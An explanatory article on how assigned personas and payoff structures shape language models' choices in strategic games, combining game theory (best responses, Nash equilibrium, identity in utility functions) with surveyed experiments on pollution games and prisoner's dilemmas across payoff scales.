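# How Assigned Roles Change the Strategic Choices of Language Models

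## Personas, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A persona is a description of the character a language model should play, such as an occupation with motives. A developer or researcher includes it in the text the model receives before its task. In a strategic task, where each choice has gains and losses, the model can choose based on the stated payoffs or act as the persona would, and these sometimes lead to different choices.

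*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested the same models with and without personas in a four-player game about environmental policy. A model cast as the industrialist was told "You run a major manufacturing conglomerate, balancing profits and public scrutiny", that it liked profitability, and that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation. A model without a persona was told only that it was a numbered player in a strategic game and should choose from the payoff information. In one scenario, a debt crisis, polluting earns the industrialist between 9.5 and 15 points, depending on what the other three players do, while clean production never earns more than 3. A numbered player in the same position who wants points should therefore pollute. The industrialist also has scandals to consider, but the model isn't told how many points a scandal would take away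 or whether the payoffs already include that loss.

### How earlier text conditions a choice

Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict how a great many documents continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting this well requires some representation of the people in the text. In their example, a short story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants.

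The model produces its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If x is the whole prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer, then

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The prompt x appears in every factor. A persona is part of x, and so are the story, the payoffs and the list of permitted actions; they all reach the model as one sequence. Nothing in the formula gives a table of numbers precedence over a character sketch, so any precedence has to come from what the network learned in training. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the persona conditions the reasoning, and the reasoning then conditions the answer. And since the program usually draws each token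 at random according to the probabilities, one prompt can lead to different choices on different runs. What a persona changes is how often the model makes each choice.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which models human decisions on the workings of language models, gives an invented example. Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If the text adds that her friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A flat prohibition on apples would presumably weigh more than Bob's request. If the banana is replaced with a plate, the prompt doesn't need to warn against eating it, because the network learned in training that people don't eat plates. The choice therefore depends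 on both the prompt and what the network learned in training, so a two-line persona can bring in much that the prompt doesn't state.

### Why developers assign roles

A network that can only continue documents is awkward to use as an assistant, so developers train it further on conversations. This includes instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good replies. Marks and colleagues hold that this later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, out of the many that the network can already produce, though they are unsure how fully this explains the model's behaviour. If they are roughly right, a model given the persona of an industrialist produces what a helpful Assistant would produce when playing one, and its choices may be milder than a real industrialist's.

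Developers usually put a persona in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. Users may never see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's messages outrank those of the developer who builds an application, which outrank the user's. A role can also change rules that it never mentions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. The ranking is less useful in the factory scenario. Manoranjan and Gaikwad put the persona in the system message and the scenario, with its list of actions, in the user's message, but a payoff table gives information rather than instructions, so there may be no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

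Companies recommend roles mainly for tone and specialisation. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, even a one-sentence role, such as a coding assistant specialising in Python, focuses the model's behaviour and tone. Anthropic has also told developers that a role can improve accuracy in legal analysis or financial modelling, and can make the model write with "a CFO's brevity" when needed. This advice concerns skill and manner, but a model given the role of chief financial officer may also adopt a chief financial officer's priorities.

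Simulations need roles to be realistic. A mock climate negotiation in which every party is the same polite assistant would reveal little about governments or factories, so researchers write a persona for each stakeholder. Software makes this easy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "harness", a program wrapped around the model that constructs its prompts, manages the system prompt and processes the answers. With such a program, one model can play every role, and only the prompt differs between a minister and an activist.

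### A pollution game with two factories

We can tell whether a model follows or ignores its payoffs only if we know which actions its payoffs favor. The terms for describing this come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, the numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player.

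Suppose two factories, North and South, share a lake. Each earns 10 and can fit a filter for 4. Each factory without a filter pollutes the lake and adds 3 to both factories' water treatment costs. If both fit filters, each keeps 10 − 4 = 6. If only North pollutes, North keeps 10 − 3 = 7 and South keeps 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both pollute, each keeps 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of choices, here with North's payoff first.

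| | South: clean | South: pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **North: clean** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **North: pollute** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If South is clean, North gets 6 from installing a filter and 7 from polluting. If South pollutes, North gets 3 from installing a filter and 4 from polluting. Polluting is North's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. South faces the same payoffs, so polluting is dominant for it too. It is also dominant for the industrialist in the debt crisis, whose worst payoff from polluting (9.5) is far higher than the best payoff from clean production (3).

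A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write aᵢ for the action of player i, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else, and uᵢ for the payoff to i. The combination a* is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every action aᵢ open to that player. In the lake game, "both clean" fails the condition, because either factory can go from 6 to 7 by removing its filter. The two mixed combinations fail because the clean factory can go from 3 to 4. "Both pollute" passes, since a factory that switches alone drops from 4 to 3. It is the only equilibrium, and each factory ends up with 4 when both could have had 6.

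Each factory bears only part of the damage it does. Going without a filter saves it 4 and costs it 3, a gain of 1, while the neighbour loses 3. The harm grows with more factories. If there are n factories on the lake and k of the others pollute, a factory earns 6 − 3k if it is clean and 7 − 3k if it pollutes, so polluting still earns it 1 more. When all n pollute, each earns 10 − 3n, which is 4 for two factories and −2 for four, compared with 6 if all had stayed clean. This is called the tragedy of the commons. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968 with the example of herders who each add animals to a shared pasture until it is ruined.

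The ruin depends on the incentives, which people can change. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that looked after shared resources for generations under their own rules. A tax can also change the incentives. If each polluting factory pays a tax of 2, polluting earns 5 and filtering earns 6 when the other factory filters. When the other factory pollutes, polluting earns 2 and filtering earns 3. Clean is now the dominant action, and "both clean" is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore be good or bad. Manoranjan and Gaikwad accordingly use the concept to diagnose whether behaviour fits the incentives, without suggesting that the fit is desirable.

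A game can also have more than one equilibrium and no dominant action. This happens if the tax is removed and the filters are replaced by a joint treatment plant that costs each factory 4 and works only if both pay. If both pay, each gets 6. If only one pays, it gets 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 and the other gets 4. If neither pays, each gets 4. Each factory therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so both paying and neither paying are equilibria. A persona that makes a model more likely to pay in this game may only affect which equilibrium the players reach, without overriding any incentive.

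### Following the role or following the payoffs

A model's choice is identity-driven if it follows the assigned role regardless of the payoffs, and payoff-driven if it follows the stated payoffs regardless of the role. Suppose a model is in charge of North and has the persona of an environmental activist. If its choice is identity-driven, it fits the filter with or without the tax. If its choice is payoff-driven, it fits the filter only when there is a tax and pollutes otherwise, and it would do the same with the persona of an industrialist. A single choice can be consistent with both explanations, as when the activist fits the filter under the tax, so a test that distinguishes them has to vary roles and payoffs independently.

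March and Olsen (1998) had already drawn this contrast for people and states in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*. Under their "logic of expected consequences", actors choose by judging the likely results for their own objectives, knowing that others do the same. Under the "logic of appropriateness", actors take up an identity or role and match its obligations to the situation. Olsen and March (2004) write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow the rules of an identity or role because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

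March and Olsen did not think that anyone follows only one of the two logics, and they described several ways the two might combine. One possibility is that the clearer logic wins. Actors then tend to calculate when their preferences and the consequences are precise but their identity is vague, and to act the part when their identity is clear but the consequences are not. Applied to prompts, though only as an analogy, this suggests that a numbered player with a full payoff table will calculate, while a vividly described activist in a story without numbers will behave as an activist. It doesn't suggest which logic will win for an industrialist who has both a character and a complete table.

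The social scientists' distinction also differs slightly from the one between identity-driven and payoff-driven choices, because a role can change what someone wants without changing how they calculate. Suppose the activist running North, in the game without the tax, counts each point that South loses as a fraction w of a point lost to North. Polluting gains North 1 point and takes 3 from South, so the activist installs the filter whenever 3w is greater than 1, or w is greater than one third. The activist reasons entirely from consequences but weighs them differently from the stated payoffs. The choice still responds to those payoffs. With w at one half, the activist buys a filter that costs 4 but refuses one that costs 5, because polluting would then gain North 2 points and the activist would count South's loss as only 1.5. The choice therefore depends on both the role and the payoffs, so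 it is neither purely identity-driven nor purely payoff-driven.

Leibo and colleagues go further and treat calculation itself as a kind of role-following, a learned practice that people use where they have learned that it is appropriate. March and Olsen had recorded the same view among scholars of appropriateness, along with the opposite one, that rules and roles are only devices for getting good consequences efficiently. Leibo and colleagues write each logic as a list of questions. The calculating actor asks what its options are, what consequences each would have, and which has the highest expected value. The other actor asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. In a related work, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a language model answers this second list in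 order, and its earlier answers feed into the last one, which becomes the action.

If calculation can be a role, the unnamed player in the pollution case has a role too. The prompt "You are a player in a strategic game" describes a kind of person, and textbooks describe such players as maximising their payoffs. A model that pollutes under that prompt may be responding to the payoffs themselves, or it may be imitating the player described in textbooks.

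## How to tell a role-following model from a payoff-following one

How a model responds when its persona or payoffs change depends on how it chooses, and four simple kinds of chooser are a useful starting point. A maximiser makes only payoff-driven choices, taking the action with the highest stated payoff, and a role-follower makes only identity-driven ones. A weigher gives the role a value of its own, adds that value to the stated payoffs and takes the action with the highest total. A fixed chooser takes the same action whatever its persona and payoffs, perhaps because training gave it a strong preference for green options.

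### A worked example

Suppose polluting pays 15 points and clean production pays 3, and the model running the factory has the persona of an environmental activist. The maximiser pollutes and the role-follower produces cleanly. For the weigher, let v be the value in points that the persona adds to clean production. The weigher goes clean if

3 + v > 15, that is, if v > 12.

When v is 14, clean production is worth 17 to a model that weighs payoffs and polluting is worth 15, so the model produces cleanly. If the payoff from polluting is 20 instead, it pollutes. A role-following model would produce cleanly even if that payoff were 2,000.

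The table shows what each chooser does after one change to this starting point. The weigher's v is 14, and the fixed chooser leans towards clean production. The role swap makes the chooser an industrialist, which adds 14 points to polluting for the weigher.

| | Maximiser | Role-follower | Weigher | Fixed chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: activist, polluting pays 15, clean 3 | pollute | clean | clean | clean |
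| Role swapped for an industrialist | pollute | pollute | pollute | clean |
| Payoffs reversed: polluting pays 3, clean 15 | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| Gap widened: polluting pays 20, clean 3 | pollute | clean | pollute | clean |
| Persona removed | pollute | no prediction | pollute | clean |

Swapping the role identifies the fixed chooser. Reversing the payoffs identifies the maximiser, because it is the only one that changes its choice. The role-follower and the weigher respond identically to both changes and differ only when the payoff gap widens. Removing the persona doesn't reliably separate them, because a role-follower without a role may act like a textbook strategic player and pollute, as the weigher does.

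A weigher with a v of 5 would make the same choice as the maximiser in every row. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to narrow the gap between the two payoffs, for instance by setting the payoff for polluting at 7. The weigher then chooses clean production, which is worth 8 to it, while the maximiser still pollutes.

The numbers 15 and 3 come from the debt crisis in Manoranjan and Gaikwad, but the example simplifies their game. The industrialist earns 15 by polluting when none of the other three players takes the green action, and 3 by producing cleanly when all of them do. With the others' moves held fixed, polluting earns 15.5 points more than producing cleanly if none of them acts green, and only 6.5 more if all do. A weigher with a v of 10 would therefore pollute if it expected none of the others to act green and produce cleanly if it expected all of them to. Since the players can't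 see each other's moves, a clean choice may come from a strong attachment to the role or from an expectation that the others will act green.

### Measuring what a role is worth

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, avoid that ambiguity by telling the model which rule its partner will follow. They use personas to give models different priorities in three games about contributions and shared resources, and then work backwards from the choices to the priorities. Their model of the chooser is an elaborate weigher. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, its utility is

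U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θₙE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E the environmental outcome. The weight θₘ measures how much money matters, θₐ how much of that concern goes to the partner, θₑ how much the model dislikes inequality and θₙ how much it cares about the environment. Across 500 scenarios per game, they vary the environmental stakes, the returns and the partner's rule, so that different priorities often favour different actions.

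Real choices are also noisy. Abels and colleagues assume that better actions are more probable without being certain. Applied to the factory, their rule becomes

P(clean) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(3 + v − 15)))

where β is the precision, or how closely choices track values. At zero the model picks at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the better action. Suppose a model goes clean in 73% of runs. A v of 14 with a β of 0.5 gives that rate, but so does a v of 13 with a β of 1. When polluting pays 20, the first pair of values predicts 18% clean choices and the second only 2%. Repeating one scenario many times therefore can't pin down the value of the role, while testing several gaps can.

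Some doubt remains even when the gaps are varied. A model that contributes little to a common fund may care little about others, or it may fail to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues estimate concern for others and planning together, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a unique separation of the two. The estimate for a role may also differ between games. When they told models to care only about the environment, the average estimate of θₙ, which would be 1 under full compliance, was 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.42 in one about a depletable resource. They leave open whether the models applied the instruction differently or whether priorities are easier to infer from one game than the other.

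A model that never changes its choice is even harder to classify. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) couldn't estimate what Gemini-3.1-Pro with a student persona would pay for other hotel room features, because it always took the cheapest room. *More Than Just Style* (2026) provides more informative evidence from a bargaining test that compared two personality types, labelled T and F, as a buyer's offer rose. F walked away from low offers more often than T, but in two models the difference shrank as the offers improved. A model that weighs payoffs against its role would behave this way, because a good enough offer would outweigh the personality's reluctance, whereas a pure role-follower would keep walking away.

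### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

If every payoff is ten times larger, polluting yields 150 and clean production yields 30. The maximiser still pollutes, because multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two payoffs is larger. In the standard account, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities represent a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For any positive λ and any c, the utilities u and λu + c therefore describe the same preferences and give the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

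Scaling the payoffs can change the weigher's choice if v stays at 14. Multiplying all payoffs by λ makes the gap 12λ, so the weigher chooses clean production only if v > 12λ. If the payoffs double, the gap is 24 and the weigher pollutes. If they are divided by ten, the gap is 1.2 and a v of 2 is enough for clean production. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested models at ten payoff scales in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They explain that scaling should leave behaviour unchanged only if the stated payoffs are the model's only objective and the form of the numbers doesn't affect its choice. A persona line such as "You are selfish" stays the same when the payoffs are scaled.

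Some role values, however, grow with the payoffs. The activist in the lake game counted a fraction w of the neighbouring factory's losses as its own. If all the payoffs double, those losses double too, and the activist still installs the filter whenever w is above one third. Stable behaviour under scaling therefore doesn't rule out a weigher.

A change in behaviour when the payoffs are scaled doesn't prove that a model is a weigher, either. A noisy maximiser with a β of 0.1 pollutes in about 77% of runs when the gap is 12 and in nearly all of them when it is 120. But it pollutes more often than not at every scale, whereas a weigher can go from mostly clean to mostly polluting. Adding 100 to every payoff is a useful control because it leaves the gap at 12, so none of the four choosers should react. If a model does react, it is responding to how the numbers look rather than to the gap between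 them.

### Identity inside the utility function

Economists had to deal with choosers like the weigher long before language models. In standard models, people wanted goods, money or leisure, and their sense of who they were played no part. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, put it into the utility function:

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here aⱼ is what person j does, a₋ⱼ is what others do, and Iⱼ is j's identity or self-image. Identity depends on the social categories j belongs to, how well j fits their ideals, and whether people follow the behavior prescribed for those categories. Akerlof and Kranton use this to explain why graduates give to their own university when another charity might do more with the money.

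In their simplest model, everyone thinks of themselves as a Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. A person who prefers Activity Two gains V by doing it but loses Iₛ in self-image, so she never does it if Iₛ is greater than V. In the factory example, V is the 12 points gained by polluting and Iₛ is v, so she never pollutes if v is greater than 12, which is also the weigher's condition.

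The model includes a second reason to conform. Another Green, whose own identity suffers when she breaks the rule, may retaliate and reduce her payoff by L. If V is 12, Iₛ is 5 and L is 10, her self-image alone wouldn't stop her, but a credible threat of retaliation would, since 5 + 10 is more than 12. Similarly, Manoranjan and Gaikwad's industrialist, which has scandals to consider, may make a clean choice because it is in character or because it guards against regulation.

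*Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (Oh, 2021) describes a field experiment that shows how to separate these motives in people. Male labourers in rural Odisha, India, considered jobs that included a task associated with a particular caste, such as washing clothes, or a similar task with no such association, such as washing farming tools. Comparing workers from different castes served as a role swap, because washing clothes conflicts with some workers' identity and fits others'. Oh also varied whether workers' choices would become public. This made little difference, so fear of others' opinions was probably not the main motive.

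In a second experiment, with 106 workers, Oh widened the gap. Workers could earn a bonus of 30 to 3,000 rupees, on top of a daily wage of 300, for switching briefly to another task. To avoid as little as ten minutes of work associated with another caste, 43% gave up at least ten times their daily wage, 28 percentage points more than for the comparison tasks. Some workers thus behaved like role-followers, but most of those who accepted the caste-associated work did so for a tenth of a day's wage or less. Oh cites a theory by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole that could explain the refusals. In this theory, even considering how much money they would take to betray an identity tells people something unwelcome about themselves, so they refuse any amount. But no experiment can offer an unlimited bonus, so a worker who refuses 3,000 rupees might accept 30,000, and a model that keeps to its role at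 every gap tested may still be a weigher with a very large v.

### Is following the role a mistake?

If a persona sets a model's goals, a model that gives up points to stay in character may simply be following instructions. Points in a prompt matter to a model only as much as its training and instructions make them matter. An instruction to be an activist also implies what to value, and a developer who writes it presumably wants an activist's choices. Akerlof and Kranton make the same argument about people. In their model of poverty and social exclusion, working is "maximizing" for someone who identifies with the dominant culture but not for someone who rejects it, and they deny that the second person is irrational.

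Whether the model has made a mistake depends on what the payoffs stand for. If they already include everything the activist cares about, a model that adds extra value for clean production counts it twice. If they are only profits, the persona supplies values that the table leaves out. Some personas also change the payoffs themselves. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the business traveller's company paid for everything, so a model that booked a more expensive room was responding to a changed incentive.

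An experimenter can answer the objection by stating the objective in the prompt. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's prompt variants keeps the persona but tells each player to "maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix" and to use the persona only for style. If a model still gives up points under this prompt, obedience can't explain it. A weigher that followed the instruction would set v to zero and maximise its payoff, so any remaining v is a bias the instruction failed to remove.

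The model may also be unable to work out which action pays most. *More Than Just Style* gave models the expected payoffs of risky options without changing the options' probabilities or outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B then changed 82.5% of its choices when assigned personality T and 50% when assigned personality F. A maximiser that had already calculated the payoffs correctly would have had little reason to change. The experimenter should therefore also give the same instruction without a persona. If the model then chooses the highest-paying action, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for its choice in character.

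The instruction also limits the experiment to testing whether a model can set its persona aside when told to, which matters to a developer who wants a persona only for tone. The experiment doesn't measure how much the persona affects the model's choices when the prompt doesn't say what takes priority.

### Which designs can separate the four

Comparing a persona with no persona, as Manoranjan and Gaikwad do, can show that the prompt matters, but it can't distinguish a model that simply follows its role from one that weighs the role against the payoffs. It is weaker still if the baseline prompt also tells the model to use the payoffs, because then two things change at once. Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that their design separates identity-driven from payoff-driven behaviour, since maximisers should reach an equilibrium with or without personas. That argument covers models that follow only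 the role or only the payoffs, but not models that weigh both.

A better test pairs each of two opposed personas with each of two opposite sets of payoffs. It identifies the maximiser, the role-follower and the fixed chooser, provided the story stays the same when the payoffs reverse. The weigher can still look like a role-follower if v is above 12, or like a maximiser if v is below 12.

To identify a weigher, an experimenter needs to test opposed personas across a range of payoff gaps, from those that strongly favour clean production to those that strongly favour pollution. The prompts should state the other players' moves and vary the order of the options, in case the model favours the first one listed. A maximiser switches when the two payoffs are equal, whatever its persona. Neither a role-follower nor a fixed chooser switches as the gap changes, but the role-follower's choice depends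 on its persona. A weigher switches at a gap that depends on its persona. Suppose a model without a persona produces cleanly until polluting earns 4 points more, and the same model as an activist does so until polluting earns 14 points more. The persona accounts for 10 of those 14 points, because the threshold was already 4 without it.

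## Personality instructions and story frames in two-player games

The two factories on the lake were playing a prisoner's dilemma, the most studied two-player game. Each player can cooperate, as a factory does by fitting its filter, or defect, as a factory does by polluting. The game suits research on roles because defecting is clearly the dominant action, giving a player the higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does. An experimenter can change one line about the player's character, leave the rest of the prompt alone and count how often the model makes each choice. That line is often a disposition instruction, such as "You are selfish", which gives the model a trait but no occupation.

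In most experiments the same two players meet for several rounds. This makes a cooperative choice harder to interpret, because a player that cares only about points may cooperate early to win the partner's cooperation later. In theory this reason disappears when both players know which round is the last. Neither can gain by cooperating in the final round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People and language models often cooperate anyway.

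### Early experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one of twelve characters before it played six rounds. There were three characters of each type: cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish. Most had an occupation, such as the "ruthless equities trader", the social worker and the "shrewd businessperson", and one of the altruists was a devoted environmentalist. Three neutral prompts served as controls: "You are a helpful assistant", a line about taking part in a psychology experiment, and a blank prompt.

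Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other earned nothing. The partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, copying the model's previous choice after a fixed opening move. Phelps and Russell also varied details that should not matter, such as capitalization and the order of the options. The same characters also played a dictator game, in which the model decides how to share money and the partner has to accept.

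| Character | Mean cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Mean cooperation, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The characters' cooperation rates ranked roughly as their descriptions suggest. Selfish characters cooperated far more in the repeated game than in the dictator game, where the partner can't reciprocate. With two of the three versions of GPT-3.5, selfish characters also cooperated less with partners that defected. With the newest version, altruistic characters cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did, as expected if the model were simply following its role.

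The prompt, however, told the model that the object was to earn as much money as possible and that its decisions would be consistent with its role, and these instructions could conflict. An environmentalist that cooperated followed its role but perhaps neglected the goal of earning money. Since the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma never changed, the results can't show how much money it would have taken to make the environmentalist defect.

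Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, mixed roles and payoffs even more openly. Guo told GPT-4 to pretend to be a human with three features: "payoff maximization", "strategic thinking", and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Two copies then played five rounds, earning $200 each if both cooperated and $100 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned $300 and the other got nothing. Guo ran 100 games for each pairing.

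| Pairing | Cooperative choices | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|
| Fair with fair | 99.4% | 0% |
| Fair with selfish | 18.9% | 64.4% |
| Selfish with selfish | 9.1% | 84.4% |

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so the last column shows how often the players reach equilibrium. This rate falls from 84.4% to zero when one trait changes in both prompts, even though both prompts include an instruction to maximise payoffs.

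The middle row shows that a player's cooperation rate can be a misleading measure of its character. Neither player knew the other's trait, and the fair one almost always cooperated in the first round. After a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated again only 2.3% of the time, so for most of the game it looked much like its selfish partner. Its fairness showed after rounds in which it had defected against a cooperator, when it cooperated next 75% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the selfish player.

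Some of the cooperation came from a mistake in reasoning. Two fair players still cooperated in the last round, when their choices could no longer affect later rounds. Guo found that in some of its explanations, GPT-4 wrote mistakenly that defecting might make the other player defect in the same round. A player who believes this has a reason to cooperate even if it cares only about its own payoff.

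### Changing the payoffs under the same story

Neither experiment varied the payoffs of its prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) varied them by using four games, and paired each game with five stories. The stories were a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference of industry leaders making a joint commitment on environmental regulation, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends seeking a compromise. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played 300 single-round games of every combination.

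The four games place the same four payoffs, 10, 5, 3 and 2, in different positions.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | always defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | always cooperate |

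The Prisoner's Delight uses the same story as the Prisoner's Dilemma but has the opposite dominant action. A model that chooses by payoffs should therefore switch actions between the two games, while one that follows the story should choose the same action in both.

GPT-4 was mostly payoff-driven by this test. It always cooperated in the Prisoner's Delight and mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the chat between friends it cooperated in every game. GPT-3.5 was closer to being story-driven. In the story about colleagues, its defection rate did not differ statistically significantly between any of the four games. LLaMa-2 responded to both the story and the payoffs.

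This is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 follows roles, though. It often defected in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting loses points whatever the other player does. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one such choice, it treated 2 points as more than 3. A model that can't compare the payoffs will seem to ignore them, leaving only the story to guide its choices.

GPT-4 also used the payoffs more crudely than it first appears. It treated Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt much like the Prisoner's Delight. It could have produced this pattern with a simple rule, cooperating when mutual cooperation offers the highest payoff, 10, and defecting when defecting against a cooperator does. Following that rule doesn't require working out a best response, which in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt depends on what the other player will do.

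### "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish" at ten payoff scales

These early results suggested that a trait in the prompt pushes choices, on average, in the direction its wording implies. Han and colleagues found that with newer models it often doesn't. They tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, with the number of rounds known in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed penalties for two actions called Option A and Option B, and instructed the player to keep its total penalty low. It also included either the line "You are cooperative" or the line "You are selfish". Each player could see the other's past moves but not the other's trait line.

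The basic penalties are these, with the player's own first. Lower is better.

| | Other player: A | Other player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Player: B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lower numbers are better in this game. Option A is dominant because it gives a player 6 instead of 10 if the other player chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if the other player chooses B. But two players who both choose B get 2 each, while two who both choose A get 6 each, so B is the cooperative action.

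Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by the same number λ and changed nothing else in the prompt. They used ten values of λ, four of which appear here.

| λ | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defect alone | Cooperate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

With five models, ten scales, five languages, four pairings of the two lines and ten repetitions, this came to 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

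Scaling the penalties alone changed how often every model cooperated, although a player that cares only about the penalties has no reason to react to scaling. Grok reacted most, cooperating across all languages in 27% of rounds at the smallest scale and in 91% when the penalties were twice the basic ones. Claude's rate stayed between 37% and 45%. The models' rates also changed in different directions, so the average over the five describes none of them well.

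The effect of the trait line also depended on the scale. The next table gives the cooperation rate under "You are cooperative" minus the rate under "You are selfish", in percentage points. A positive number means that cooperation was higher under the cooperative line, as its wording suggests.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalty above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
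| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line than under the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative line, as expected, while Qwen3 and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one, and the effect in GPT-5.4 Nano was too small to distinguish from zero. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more under the cooperative line throughout, by 58 points at the small scales and 68 points at the larger ones. Han and colleagues reported this model's results in their supplement because its maker had released it only as a provisional preview.

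Claude and Gemini switch abruptly between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. The difference goes from −23.2 to +20.6 points in Claude and from −57.8 to +12.2 in Gemini. Two researchers who each tested Claude at a single scale, one with a largest penalty of 1 and the other with 10, would reach opposite conclusions about whether it plays the character in its prompt.

None of the four simple choosers behaves like this. Only a weigher's response to the line should depend on the scale, and if the role value is fixed, that response would be strongest when the penalties are small. Defecting saves a player 2 or 4 points at the basic scale but only 0.02 or 0.04 at the smallest, so a weigher that places even a slight value on being cooperative should cooperate there. Claude and Gemini did the opposite at the small scales.

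Han and colleagues list several possible causes and don't choose between them. The story and the trait line stay the same while the numbers change, so their weight relative to the numbers may shift. Fractions below 1 rarely appear as rewards or penalties in ordinary text, and models split them into different tokens from whole numbers. Companies also train their models differently. A small check on Gemini 3.5 is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation about fractions. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. But that check looked at the overall cooperation rate, and the reversal of the trait line's effect may have another cause.

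### Cooperative with whom?

Qwen3 is the extreme case. Across all scales and languages, it cooperated in 7.2% of rounds when told "You are cooperative" and in 79.8% when told "You are selfish".

Han and colleagues make no claim about the cause, but they think the most likely reading is that the story leaves open whom the player should cooperate with. A suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogator. In the usual telling, cooperating with the interrogator means informing on the partner, which game theorists call defecting. The options have neutral labels, so Qwen3 would have to infer from the penalties that choosing A means informing.

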